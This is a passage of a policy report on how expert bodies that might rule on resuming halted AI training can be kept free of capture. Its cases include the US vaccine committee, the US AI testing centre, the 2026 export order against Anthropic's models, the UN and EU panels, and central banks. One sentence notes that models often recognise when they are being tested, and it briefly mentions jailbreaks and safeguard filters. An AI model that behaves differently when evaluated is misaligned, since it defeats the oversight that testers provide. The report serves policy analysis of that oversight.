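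Some people also oppose slowing AI out of conviction. Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. A person who believed that would vote to end a halt even after selling all their shares in AI companies.

The two charges call for partly different protections. Disclosure rules and a duty to sell investments would deal with much of the acceleration camp's influence, because many of its best-known members have large holdings. Those rules would do less about the safety camp, which gets more of its money from grants and salaries. But Anthropic's flotation has made some people in that camp rich, so the difference is shrinking.

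### How the US vaccine committee changed hands

The closest recent case of a committed camp taking over an expert body is that of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. According to the U.S. government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), working groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts, changes or rejects the result. Health insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends.

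In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration approved eight new members of the US vaccine advisory committee, reportedly to protect it from the incoming administration, according to Wikipedia's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. On 9 June the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, dismissed all 17 members. He said their financial ties to drug companies had created conflicts of interest. But Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that the share of members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

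Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later. Filling a seat used to take about two years, with a public call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee. By March 2026 the 15 members included a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon, an emergency physician and a professor of operations management. Kennedy had also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups, calling the societies special interest groups.

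The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it replaced the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with individual decisions. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents choose whether newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine when the mother tests negative for the virus. Kennedy's department also changed the schedule twice without consulting the committee. In January 2026 the department cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11.

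The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups sued. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Brian Murphy (2026) found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, including two he assumed were qualified because Kennedy appointed them after the groups filed their request. He concluded that the new membership probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee to be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions it performs. He suspended 13 appointments, the three votes and the January schedule.

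Murphy acknowledged that he relied on a thin record. The government gave him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer allied with Kennedy, blames the government's lawyers for this and insists that the members had plenty of relevant experience. He also defends the replacements as a move towards balance, arguing that the old members cared almost only about promoting vaccines.

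The government appealed only the part of the order that suspended the 13 members. Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 6 October some of the appeal judges doubted whether the law allowed Murphy to block the appointments. The court did not rule that day.

The US vaccine advisory committee, ACIP, has not met since December 2025, so insurers do not yet have to cover a new flu vaccine that regulators approved in August. According to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, experts told The Guardian that nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing new members by the proper procedure. Kennedy's department opened nominations on 30 October but, according to Demasi's (2026) *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*, did not say whether it would replace the suspended members.

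Medical bodies have partly worked around the committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes its own vaccine schedule, which covers 18 diseases, and more than 12 national medical societies have endorsed it, according to YubaNet. Doctors now have two competing sources of expert advice, and the law ties insurance coverage to the committee's advice even though the committee cannot meet.

Many of Kennedy's appointees seem to think they are correcting a bias. One of them, Retsef Levi, said in The Defender's *RFK Jr. Overhauls ACIP Rules to Focus More on Vaccine Injuries* that the committee's new rules were a step towards a fuller assessment of benefits and risks. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, the campaign group Kennedy used to lead. Its lawyer called the earlier membership a "captured committee". The accusation of capture thus helped to justify replacing everyone at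 once, and the accusations against AI evaluators could do the same.

### Telling a camp from a consensus

Nearly all vaccine scientists agree that vaccines are worth giving, and a campaigner could call them a camp. Three questions help to distinguish expert agreement from a committed camp.

The most useful test is whether a member can say in advance what evidence would change her vote. Someone who would honour the conditions for ending a halt in Scher and colleagues' draft passes, though those conditions are vague. Someone who thinks superintelligence should never exist fails. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how he would know. Under a more precise draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, defined as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.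 On the other side, Andreessen's manifesto allows for no result that would justify a halt. An investor who would accept a halt after a documented loss of control could pass by writing down what would count as loss of control.

Members should also be willing to let people outside their network repeat their work. Safety testers publish many of their methods but, for good reason, withhold the details of biological weapons tests. The acceleration camp's main claim, that delay causes deaths, depends on forecasts that nobody can repeat as an experiment. Developers have also limited their embedded evaluators' access to protect trade secrets.

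The third question is whether the same funders and employers support most of the people who agree. They do in both camps, but this is the weakest test. Governments pay most climate scientists, and that doesn't make climate science a conspiracy. Shared funders and employers are a reason to check the answers to the first two questions more carefully.

Neither camp passes as a whole, but members of each differ enough that appointers should put the questions to candidates individually. Before her appointment, each candidate could publish one obtainable result that would make her vote to resume training and one that would make her vote to continue the pause. If the results did not have to be obtainable, a candidate could demand three million clean trials. Requiring both results would also exclude some people who deserve a seat. A specialist might have sound reasons to think that no existing test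 can show a model is safe, because models often recognise when they are being tested. She should say what kind of new method would persuade her.

### Balance rules and how to abuse them

A legal duty of balance could guard against capture, and Murphy's ruling shows that a court can enforce one, at least for a while, but someone has to decide what the committee should balance. In June 2026 the health department rewrote the vaccine committee's charter, replacing the requirement that members be vaccine experts with one that they "collectively represent a balanced range" of relevant expertise, as quoted in AONL's *HHS releases new charter for vaccine committee*. Murphy had already rejected this reasoning in March, on the ground that people outside a field do not represent points of view within it.

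An earlier administration used a conflict-of-interest rule in much the same way. In 2017 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists with EPA research grants from the agency's advisory panels, in the name of independence, but still let scientists employed by industry serve. A federal court struck the rule down in 2020. An AI body would have the same fault if it excluded anyone with a safety grant but allowed developers' former staff, or if it did the reverse.

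Balancing the two camps with equal blocks of seats would cause a different problem, because larger blocks make a restart harder to approve. If five of the 15 seats went to each camp and five to people with no fixed view, a restart would need the whole acceleration camp and every uncommitted member. With three seats for each camp, it would need the acceleration camp and only seven of the nine uncommitted members. Balancing kinds of expertise, such as security, testing and economics, is better than reserving seats for opinions.

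Balance rules are also hard to enforce. Malone and Malone report in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger* that Chief Judge David Barron asked who is harmed if an improperly formed committee meets, and doubted that a court could postpone appointments that had already taken effect. Robert Malone has a clear interest in the outcome as one of the suspended appointees, but the legal questions are real. The expert body's founding treaty would need to say who can challenge its membership and what the tribunal can order. If the halt continued by default, a challenge that froze the body would prolong it, so the tribunal should replace the disputed members within weeks and let the rest keep working.

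Splitting the power to nominate would have helped the vaccine committee more than its detailed outreach and screening rules, which Kennedy could ignore because he alone appointed and dismissed members. Malone and Malone note in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that the Biden administration also replaced two EPA science panels in 2021, and that a court rejected claims that the new ones were unbalanced. If five separate bodies each filled three seats, no single official could replace a whole panel. These bodies would have to disclose their funders, because otherwise one donor could influence several of them.

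Opposing sides could also strike names from a list, as employers and unions often do when they choose an arbitrator. Suppose nominating bodies listed 30 candidates, with nine from each camp and 12 with no fixed view. If each side struck seven names from the other camp, 16 would remain, 12 of them uncommitted, and a lottery could pick the 15 members. With this method, nobody has to define balance. But strikes remove people who have published their opinions, who often include the most knowledgeable specialists, and spare those who have kept quiet.

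Published votes and dissents would not change an outcome, as the 8 to 3 vote on hepatitis B shows. Over several years, though, they would let outsiders see whether a member had voted the same way on 20 applications with very different evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a faster check from forensic science, slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them. The expert body's staff could occasionally add a file, with the developer's name removed, on an older model whose behaviour in public use is now well known. An evaluator who called every such model dangerous, or every one safe, would reveal a fixed view. This would work best for the junior testers who score individual results, because senior members would probably recognise the model from the few there are to choose from.

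## How independent have the AI expert bodies of 2025 and 2026 been?

No existing body can decide whether halted training may resume, but several do parts of that job. A US government centre tests frontier models, a UN panel reviews the science of AI for governments, and private evaluators are starting to work inside two leading developers. In June 2026 the US government forced two models off the market and let them back within three weeks, which is the closest anyone has come to a resumption decision. Much of what the public knows about these episodes comes from unnamed officials.

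### The US testing centre

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names the centre has tested models by voluntary agreement with developers, and it cannot block a model.

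The government first changed the centre's agenda. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* relays a Wired report from early 2025 that staff had been told to prioritize reducing ideological bias in AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre was also told to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An elected government may set its agency's priorities, and neither report claims that anyone changed a test result. But an agency charged with shielding American companies from foreign rules would make a poor neutral adviser to an international body, and China would surely say so the first time a result was disputed.

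In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was gone within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in an open dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Hindustan Times, says some officials also attributed his removal to that dispute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's different account, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided on someone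 else.

Recusal could have dealt with most worries about Burns's old employer. The administration does not seem to have objected to developer experience in general, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because officials were quarrelling with one company. That is politicization, even though officials could have cited a conflict of interest as a respectable reason.

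His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and NDTV reported that the administration had not said why, so his exit is weak evidence of pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts him as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. Since Fall left, Arvind Raman has run the centre while also heading its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

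The order to stop publishing matters more than the turnover. The Journal reported in June that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop issuing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. They also had it take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. People familiar with the matter described a contest over who would control model evaluation, but a White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

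Officials have a fair argument for keeping methods secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. That argument would not justify withholding whether a model passed.

Reports disagree on how much work the centre continued out of public view. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay by a former White House staffer, repeats reports of a stop-work order that barred staff from talking to other agencies for much of the spring crisis over Anthropic's models. The Journal's sources said the staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with other agencies. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the newsletter Transformer, cites two sources who also said testing continued. These accounts could both be true if they describe different dates.

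OpenAI lobbied for the centre to keep its role and get more money. In Stigler's theory, an industry wants a regulator it can use, and a developer might well prefer civilian testers it has worked with for years to security officials who could delay a launch. But Transformer describes the centre's staff as among the strongest technical people in Washington, and a developer with nothing to hide would also want competent testers, so the lobbying is consistent with either motive.

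The centre is short of money, whatever the motive for that. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. If reports of Anthropic's commitments are right, the company will spend $15 million on computing roughly every two and a half hours.

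*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story carried by CNA in October, relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices, citing two former officials who wanted to protect people still working there. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings to suit the industry, though the article gives no example of an altered finding.

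Supporters of the move expect it to bring CAISI more influence, and perhaps more money. There is some support for this in Britain, where the chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI and, according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI has. Yet developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Closeness to power may do little harm when findings are still published, but CAISI moved closer to the president's staff while it was publishing nothing.

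A testing agency close to the administration also depends on officials who may not stay in their posts. On 19 November the administration replaced Cairncross, five weeks after the report that the centre's officials would answer to him. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, another Journal article, published in the Hindustan Times, names no source for the reason, but one person familiar with the change said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials.

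### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order that the centre's silence was supposed to accompany. It created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much blunter measure against Anthropic.

That tool was an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one named company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order therefore had the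 effect of a worldwide recall, although its text controlled only exports.

The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against sales that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. The firm grants that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave the security concern a factual basis. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

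The restart came in stages.

| Date in 2026 | What the department did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for both models | Risk that foreign military intelligence would get access |
| 26 June | Let approved partners use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5 | "Appropriate safeguards" were in place |
| 30 June | Dropped the licence requirement for both | A new assessment of the risk, and promises from Anthropic |

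The letter of 30 June is the nearest thing to a published set of criteria. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious use. These are promises about conduct rather than tests that a model could pass or fail, so another developer could not use them to work out whether its own model would be acceptable. Lutnick's public statement was even vaguer, saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He also kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

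Hyperdimensional's essay, published before the controls ended, predicted that without a standard the government would refuse every laboratory's request to release a model widely. That forecast proved wrong within days, but the complaint behind it holds up better, because the government began to say yes and developers still had no standard. Anthropic then published its own draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's safeguards, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. If the government adopts the scale, the company whose models prompted the order will have written the standard for the next order.

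Formally, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau judged the fix adequate. Baran (2026) says in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the bureau's updated evaluation justified dropping the restrictions. Most of the public technical evidence came from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company said a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. It added that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong".

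If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the government had just treated as too weak. Both judgments could be right, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have one serious gap. But CAISI had been told not to publish its assessments, so readers had only the word of Anthropic, which had passed the test. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the order and that its results had little influence. The article attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so readers who distrust the safety camp may discount its sympathy for CAISI. Its account of who took part matches Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power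 center* (2026), which also describes a clash between Cairncross and Bessent.

Anthropic's bad relations with the administration certainly affected the mood. On 11 June Andy Jassy called Bessent to warn that Anthropic's models could be jailbroken. Jassy is the chief executive of Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that Anthropic knew this could happen and released the model anyway, and others complained that it had dismissed the problem. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. One source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested a solution that no laboratory can test for: short of jailbreak-proof models, it might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels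 safe, secure and happy".

The feud is probably not the whole explanation. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. On 26 June OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel, limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic got an order rather than a request, but Fable was already on general release and GPT-5.6 was not, which may explain the difference. A written standard would have let outsiders judge whether the department would have recalled a rival's model with the same flaw. Without one, people will keep suspecting that a grudge influenced the decision, whether or not that is fair.

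The order covered release, not training, and an international body would have procedures that a cabinet secretary acting alone lacks. Still, Finke and others expect a restart to be staged, as this return was, and the staging let officials choose which organisations got Mythos 5 first. Governments outside the United States had no say in an order that cut off their citizens too, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It had a commercial reason to want such a process, but its list also covers most of what the June decision lacked.

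### The UN's panel and the EU's

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist, and member states appoint the 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly approved the first list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

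The United States lost that vote despite being the most powerful objector, whereas at the WTO a single objector could keep the appeals court empty. But the panel has no power over anything the United States wants to do, so Washington had little reason to fight harder. A body that could keep American companies from training would be a tougher test of majority appointment.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in the summer of 2026. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. But the panel does not say how much each gave, in what form or on what conditions, and it publishes no declarations of members'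 interests. The researchers say these omissions are not evidence of capture but leave outsiders with no way to rule it out.

Other scientific bodies handle experts' interests in different ways. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. WHO discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, while the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer public, itemised declarations, which seems right for AI because so many specialists have worked for developers or hold their shares.

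The criticism extends beyond donors. The panel states in its report that "no member endorses every point" but does not show where members disagreed. It warns that developers test their own systems, yet it relies heavily on their evidence. It emphasizes frontier models and catastrophic risk over harms that existing systems already cause, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. Tucker and colleagues do not doubt those members' integrity, and their own preference for more attention to existing harms is also a view about priorities. It would help readers on either side if the panel published an explanation of how it ranked its topics.

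These critics also find it unclear whether governments can edit the panel's conclusions, as they edit the IPCC's summaries. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, records of its deliberations and the competing views where members disagree, which it could do without anyone's permission. Their other proposals need action from member states and the UN Secretariat, including pooled funding that no donor could tie to a particular output. The scientific work would also have to be separated from the panel's secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. Virginia Dignum, one of the five critics, supported creating the panel and served on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

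The European Union's AI Act started with a stricter rule, requiring members of its scientific panel of independent experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each member must publicly declare their interests, and none may take instructions from anyone. The panel can warn the EU's AI Office about a dangerous model, which gives it a more direct role in enforcement than the UN's panel has. But the European Commission selects all the members, up to 60, for renewable two-year terms. A member who hopes to stay therefore has to please the Commission every two years, a problem that a single long term would avoid. The declarations would also need to cover past jobs and shares to reveal the ties that matter most in this field.

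Members of an international body may be unable to check its evidence. Adan and colleagues looked at three joint testing exercises by the ten-member network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led the 2025 exercise. Kenya's institute, the only African member, wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for it and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show it running any model. If an expert body relied on national institutes for testing, it could have 15 voting members but only two or three countries able to repeat a result, and the other members would have to vote on results they could not check.

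### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. Its funding includes about $17 million in donations announced in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. This makes it more independent than Gujarat's auditors were before the reform, but developers can still withhold model access and computing credits.

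Developers can also use access to control publication. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. METR said it had not accepted this for its other published reports. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cut a finding, and some review is reasonable when a company shares trade secrets. But when a developer must approve a report, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators softened it in advance.

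Kalkar and colleagues describe the same imbalance across the field, with developers deciding what an evaluator may assess and what becomes public, and demanding very short turnaround times. The "employee-like" access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could reduce some of this imbalance, or it could lead to the kind of deference that Beim's team found at the New York Fed. The Associated Press notes that the companies can still limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

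Embedded evaluators would rely heavily on staff who tell them where to look, which is why the dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 matter. Two former employees link the dismissals to contact with outside assessors, and OpenAI disputes that. Outsiders would need personnel files and internal messages to tell which account is right, and companies seldom release either. Whichever is right, employees who believe the former staff will think twice before talking to an assessor. An expert body could require that employees be free to speak to its evaluators without permission. It could also require a developer that dismisses someone within, say, a year of such a conversation to show an outside tribunal the reasons. Some people would then talk to evaluators mainly to protect their jobs, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

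Kalkar and colleagues propose replacing the developer's control with rules fixed in advance. Before testing, the evaluator would write down the question, the model version and the evidence it needs. A developer that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a company could not improve its result by withholding data. This would suit a resumption decision well, provided that the halt continued when the evidence was insufficient.

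Their publication plan is less suitable. The company and an oversight body would see the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of the result, the conditions and the limitations. That may be enough for a hiring tool, but rival developers and independent scientists would need much more detail to spot a mistake in a decision to restart frontier training. The body could publish its reasoning and still withhold dangerous methods.

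American lawmakers are already building parts of such a system. A California law of September 2026 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems, but does not require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly audits by outside auditors who are "financially independent" of them. A federal bill introduced in July would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. A separate discussion draft would give most of the licensing to CAISI. Under that draft, even auditors who took no money from developers could need a licence from CAISI, whose director lost his job within days.

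## Which expert bodies have resisted capture, and what protected them?

The AI bodies of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show which protections last. Central banks, the ozone treaty's technical panels, the UN's cancer research agency and the American board that investigates air crashes have all come under heavy pressure from governments or companies for decades, and all still do their jobs. Central banks offer the best evidence, because researchers can compare dozens of them, including many that lost their independence. The others are single cases, so researchers have to infer the link between a rule and a good outcome from the details of a few disputes.

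### What protects a central bank

Governments facing an election usually want the central bank to keep interest rates low, because cheap borrowing tends to raise employment first and prices later. An early restart of AI training would tempt governments in the same way.

Many countries don't let politicians set interest rates directly. The governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, a president can remove them only "for cause", and the Fed covers its costs from its own income. Board members of the European Central Bank serve a single eight-year term. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments and forbid governments to try to influence them. Every member state would have to agree to change these rules.

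*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) is the standard test of whether laws protecting central bank independence work. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the laws of 72 countries from 0 to 1 on 16 criteria, such as who can dismiss the governor and how much the bank may lend to the government. Between 1950 and 1989, industrial countries whose laws gave central banks more independence had lower inflation. They estimated that an increase as large as the gap between Norway (0.17) and West Germany (0.69) in the 1980s would lower inflation from 8% to about 4.5%.

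The limits on the central bank's lending to the government accounted for this result. Rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. The law seems to have helped most when it barred the central bank from granting the most tempting request, which was to print money to cover the government's deficit. A treaty on AI training could do something similar by listing exemptions that the expert body has no power to grant.

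In developing countries, the legal independence of central banks made no measurable difference to inflation. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom he offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and governors lasted about 13 months on average. How often governors actually changed was a better predictor of inflation in these countries. Cukierman and colleagues' estimates imply that if a country with 20% inflation began replacing its governor every two years instead of every four, its inflation would rise to about 31%.

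Some of that link runs the other way, because governors are also more likely to lose their jobs when inflation is high. Cukierman and colleagues found that inflation and turnover each predicted the other a decade later. Later work is less favourable to both measures. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) finds that turnover is often no longer significant once the analysis includes other influences on inflation, and that where it is significant, the result depends on the countries with very high inflation. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), in *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation*, used data on 60 countries to estimate how 11 years of legal independence would have changed inflation in 2010. Their main estimate was a rise of 0.01 percentage points, with a range from a fall of 1.48 to a rise of 1.50. That range is too wide to rule out a useful effect, and some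 of their other methods suggested a fall of up to 0.6 points.

Rapid turnover is a warning sign of lost independence that outsiders can see without secret information. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022, although energy prices and the war in Ukraine contributed. Low turnover doesn't prove independence, since a governor who always obeys may keep the job for years. Outsiders could compare how long the expert body's members actually serve with the term set in its treaty.

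The Federal Reserve's history shows that legal protections alone may do little to keep an expert body independent. Arthur Burns, its chairman from 1970 to 1978, had the same legal protection as his successors. White House tapes record President Nixon pressing him to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election, and policy did loosen. Economists still disagree about whether Burns gave in or misjudged the economy.

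### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

*Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, and the US Supreme Court answered that question in another case the same day, 29 June 2026. In August 2025, Trump had told Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that he was removing her over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denied it. She called the charge a "manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates (Khaleej Times, *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook*, 2026).

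The Supreme Court voted five to four to let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office while she challenges her removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Before a removal takes effect, the president must give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to respond, perhaps only in writing. Courts can review the president's reasons and keep the governor in office in the meantime. The majority did not fully define "cause", but said it must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how closely the alleged misconduct relates to the job. It did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify removing her.

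José Bustani of the chemical weapons agency won his case after he had lost his post, while Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve has kept voting on interest rates since the attempt to remove her. The difference is that a court could freeze her dismissal, which is good evidence for that safeguard. The safeguard is also fragile, since one more vote against her in court would have removed her.

The majority's main reason for treating the Federal Reserve differently would do little to protect an AI body. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the bank's descent from the national banks that Congress created in the country's first decades, and a new American AI agency would have no such history. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. An international body would need the same protection written into its own treaty.

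The right to a hearing may also offer little protection beyond delay if the official who brings the charges chooses who hears them. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* reports that the administration scheduled Cook's hearing for 14 December 2026 before a three-member White House committee, which her lawyer called a façade. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* quotes the lawyer's view that she had "no legal obligation" to attend.

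Individuals' resistance helped the Federal Reserve as much as its statute did. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of its chairman, Jerome Powell, over the cost of renovating two buildings. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block Trump's choice of successor. Powell apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor when his time as chairman ended, so that Trump could not fill his seat. His long term as governor allowed him to stay, but no rule required him to.

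### Why the ozone panels wanted industry in the room

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out most ozone-destroying chemicals, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees advise governments on which uses of a chemical can stop and by when. Governments nominate the members, who serve as individuals. Many members work for companies that make or use the chemicals, but governments make the final decision.

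The Montreal Protocol matters for AI because it combines a ban with exemptions. From 1992, governments could let a banned chemical stay in production only for a use that was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. An early test concerned halons, which put out fires without damaging equipment. Airlines, armed forces and computer centres depended on them, but rich countries had to stop making them at the start of 1994. The halon committee, which included people from the fire-protection industry, advised that alternatives and recycled stocks would meet the remaining need, and governments granted no exemption for that year.

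Edward Parson's 2003 history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, gives the Montreal Protocol's expert panels much of the credit for how fast the treaty moved. Members' employers wanted different things. An electronics company that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs mostly wanted a cheaper solvent, while a chemical company might have a new one to sell. An engineer who claimed that no alternative existed had to say so in front of engineers from other firms who might already be using one. Members also had a reason to take part, since committee meetings were a good place to learn how others had solved the same problem.

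Industry's presence on the panels still seems to have affected the result. Some of the favoured replacements were HFCs, which the large chemical companies made. HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the treaty's members had to agree to cut them too. This evidence is only suggestive, because those companies might have sold HFCs just as successfully without seats on the panels.

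An AI panel could copy the useful part by seating people whose employers would gain if the body refused an exemption. If a developer claimed that only a new frontier model could do some medical task, a company whose small specialised model already did it would have reason to say so. A panel of engineers from four frontier developers, all hoping for exemptions, would lack that check.

### The strawberry growers' exemption

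Methyl bromide was a harder case. American strawberry and tomato growers used the gas to kill almost everything in the soil before planting. Rich countries agreed in 1997 to stop using it by 2005, except for quarantine treatments and "critical uses". A use was critical if the user had no feasible alternative and losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption", but nobody had defined how much disruption was significant.

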